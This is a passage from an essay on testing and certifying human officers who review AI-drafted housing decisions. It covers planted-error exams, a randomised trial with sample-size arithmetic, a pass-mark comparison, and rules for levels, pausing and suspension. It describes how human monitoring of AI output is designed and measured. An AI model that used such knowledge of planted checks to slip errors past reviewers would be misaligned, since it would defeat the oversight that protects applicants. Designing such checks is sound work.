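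*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure for sorting out such cases. Physicists first checked whether a question was clear and its reference answer correct, before deciding whether the AI model had made an error or the grading software had rejected a correct answer. They examined 152 apparent failures on three sets of questions drawn from public exercises and exams, and found that only four were the model's errors.

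However, on four of the six question sets they studied, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. They would have missed any mistake that the model and the reference answer shared. An employer that rechecks its answer key only when staff complain about a lost mark will have the same problem, so it should also recheck a random sample of cases on which everyone agreed.

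A second examiner helps only if that person makes different mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research on AI agents in science, describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which a human and an AI agent agreed on 86%. A third check of the rest found errors on both sides. The review also reports that a panel of nine AI judges amounted to about two independent votes, because the models tended to make the same errors. Some of the physicists in *TheoPhysEval* had used AI to help solve their own problems, so even an answer key written by a human expert may not be fully independent of AI.

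An examiner can still test some skills without being able to solve the whole problem. She can take an output that several people have checked and change one step, such as a sign in a calculation or the month of a payslip. She then knows that this step is wrong, even if she couldn't have produced the rest. But this method tests only for errors she can think of, and a system more capable than she is may make others. In other cases, the correct answer becomes known later, as when an officer approves an AI forecast of next month's applications.

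Questions of judgement need different treatment. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is harder to tell whether people rely too much on AI when there is no clear standard for a correct answer. If the question is whether someone deliberately made herself homeless, the office could have three experienced officers decide each file separately, without seeing the draft. It could then measure detection on the files where they agree, and use the disputed files to check whether a candidate gives reasons and asks for a second opinion.

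Removing the disputed files would make the exam more reliable but less like the job. In Ansari and colleagues' study, experts cut one set of 202 physics questions to 116 by removing the flawed ones. A certifying body should say what share of an overseer's real cases are like those in its exam.

The exam should also include a few drafts that nobody could verify from the file, where the right response is to withhold approval and ask for more evidence. Most of the other files must contain enough evidence for a decision, so that candidates can't pass by always withholding approval. If an AI system becomes better than every available examiner at a task, no exam can show that an overseer recognises all its wrong answers. A certificate could then cover only narrower abilities, such as checking sources, arranging an independent test and stopping the system when that test fails.

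### A trial of the scheme

An officer who scores well on all of this may have been just as good before she joined the scheme. To find out what the scheme adds, researchers could randomly divide overseers into four groups:

- no scheme;
- training alone;
- the same training, followed by a written exam and a credential for those who pass;
- the same training, followed by a performance test and the same credential for those who pass.

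The performance test would mix drafts containing hidden errors with ordinary ones. Comparing the first two groups would show what the training does. The third group would show whether a written exam and a title add anything to the training, and the fourth would show whether a performance test works better than a written exam. Everyone should have the same time per file and the same power to reject drafts.

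Scientific journals have run trials of this kind on peer reviewers, who also look for faults in other people's work. In one, a journal invited 607 reviewers to assess reports of medical trials to which researchers had added nine major errors. Reviewers found 2.6 of the nine on average, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that short training packages brought only modest improvements.

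*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials, involving 616 reviewers, of training, mentoring or feedback, and found no effect on the quality of the reviewers' reports. The result is imprecise, and all four trials had a high risk of bias because participants dropped out. The overseer trial should therefore measure everyone it assigned to a group, including those who fail the exam or never finish the course. Leaving out people who failed would make the credential groups look better even if the scheme had taught them nothing.

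To plan the size of the trial, suppose that 60% is the detection rate in one group and the researchers want to notice a rise to 70% in another. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1²

or about 353 planted errors, if every result is independent. Results from the same person are not independent, because a careful officer tends to be careful throughout. If each person receives 20 planted errors and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the researchers must multiply 353 by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, which is 2.9. That makes about 1,024 planted errors, or about 52 people in each group and 208 in total. Eleven housing offices with 20 officers each would be enough.

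The required sample size depends heavily on the correlation, which is assumed to be 0.1. At 0.3, the trial would need about 119 people per group. A small pilot could estimate the correlation first. Planting more errors per person has limited benefit, since the trial would still need 44 people per group with 40 errors each and a correlation of 0.1. If the researchers plan three comparisons and want to limit the risk that any looks significant by chance, they need about 69 people per group with 20 errors each.

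The researchers should plant errors before the training, a month after it and six months later, because people often forget what they learn on a course. They should decide in advance how large a rise in false alarms would cancel out a gain in detection. The people who judge whether a rejection was justified should not know which group the officer is in.

The same trial could show whether either exam selects good overseers. Suppose officers who passed the written exam later catch 66% of planted errors and those who failed it catch 64%, while those who passed the performance test catch 75% and those who failed it catch 50%. The performance test would then be much more useful for deciding who should review drafts alone, even if both groups did equally well on average.

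### Comparing staff on either side of the pass mark

Some employers can't assign a credential at random, perhaps because a client or regulator expects everyone to try for it. They can instead compare staff who narrowly passed with staff who narrowly failed, as economists have done with school exit exams. Someone who scores 79 when the pass mark is 80 is probably about as able as someone who scores 80, so a sudden difference in later work at the pass mark would suggest that the credential caused it.

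The comparison has to allow for the small difference in scores. Suppose officers who scored 80 to 82 later catch 70% of planted errors, and those who scored 77 to 79 catch 64%. The groups are three marks apart on average. If, among officers with other scores, each extra mark goes with one more percentage point of errors caught, then three of the six points would have appeared without any credential, and only the other three could be its effect.

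This design shows only what passing adds, such as confidence or the authority that comes with the title, and only for people near the pass mark. It can't show whether the training works, because both groups took the course. Researchers should group people by their first attempt, since many who fail will try again. They should also check for an unusually high number of scores of exactly 80, which could mean that examiners had raised favoured candidates' scores to the pass mark.

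It also takes many candidates. If 8% of them fall into each three-mark band, researchers would need 650 candidates to find 52 people on each side, and more to allow for uncertainty about the effect of each mark. A large certifying body could do this with its existing exam records if employers agreed to plant errors afterwards.

### What should a level permit, and what should suspend it?

A level should permit only the work on which its holder has shown competence. A housing office could use three.

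| Level | Evidence required | What the officer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Training on this system, and a check that she can override a draft and pause the system | Review drafts while a colleague checks every approval |
| Independent | Enough planted errors caught at normal pace, with few false alarms | Approve the kinds of draft on which she passed |
| Senior | The same, plus a panel's review of her decisions in disputed cases | Approve refusals in disputed cases, and restart the system after a pause |

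Officers at every level should be able to pause the system. An unnecessary pause wastes some time, but a fault that keeps running may harm many applicants while a junior officer looks for someone senior. Restarting is riskier because whoever does it has to judge that the fault is gone.

Suspension rules must allow for chance. Suppose independent officers need a detection rate of 80%, and the office plants 20 errors per officer each quarter and suspends anyone who catches fewer than 14. This rule would suspend an officer whose true rate is still 80% in about 9% of quarters, and would fail to suspend one whose true rate had dropped to 60% in about 25% of quarters.

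Giving officers a second set of 20 before suspending them would reduce wrongful suspensions to less than 1%, but would also let 44% of the weaker officers keep their level. The office can soften this trade-off by having a colleague check an officer's approvals once she fails the first set. This gives applicants some protection while the office finds out whether she was unlucky. Because she returns to supervised work instead of losing her job, she also has less reason to reject everything that looks slightly odd.

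Events that call for retraining, such as a long absence or an update that brings new kinds of error, should suspend an officer's level without waiting for a test result. Sharing the answers to planted cases should also suspend a level, since the office can no longer tell whether the officer's score reflects skill.

A change in workload should have the same effect. If an officer passed while reviewing 60 drafts a day and her manager raises the quota to 120, the office should resume checking her approvals until she passes at the new pace, or return the quota to 60.
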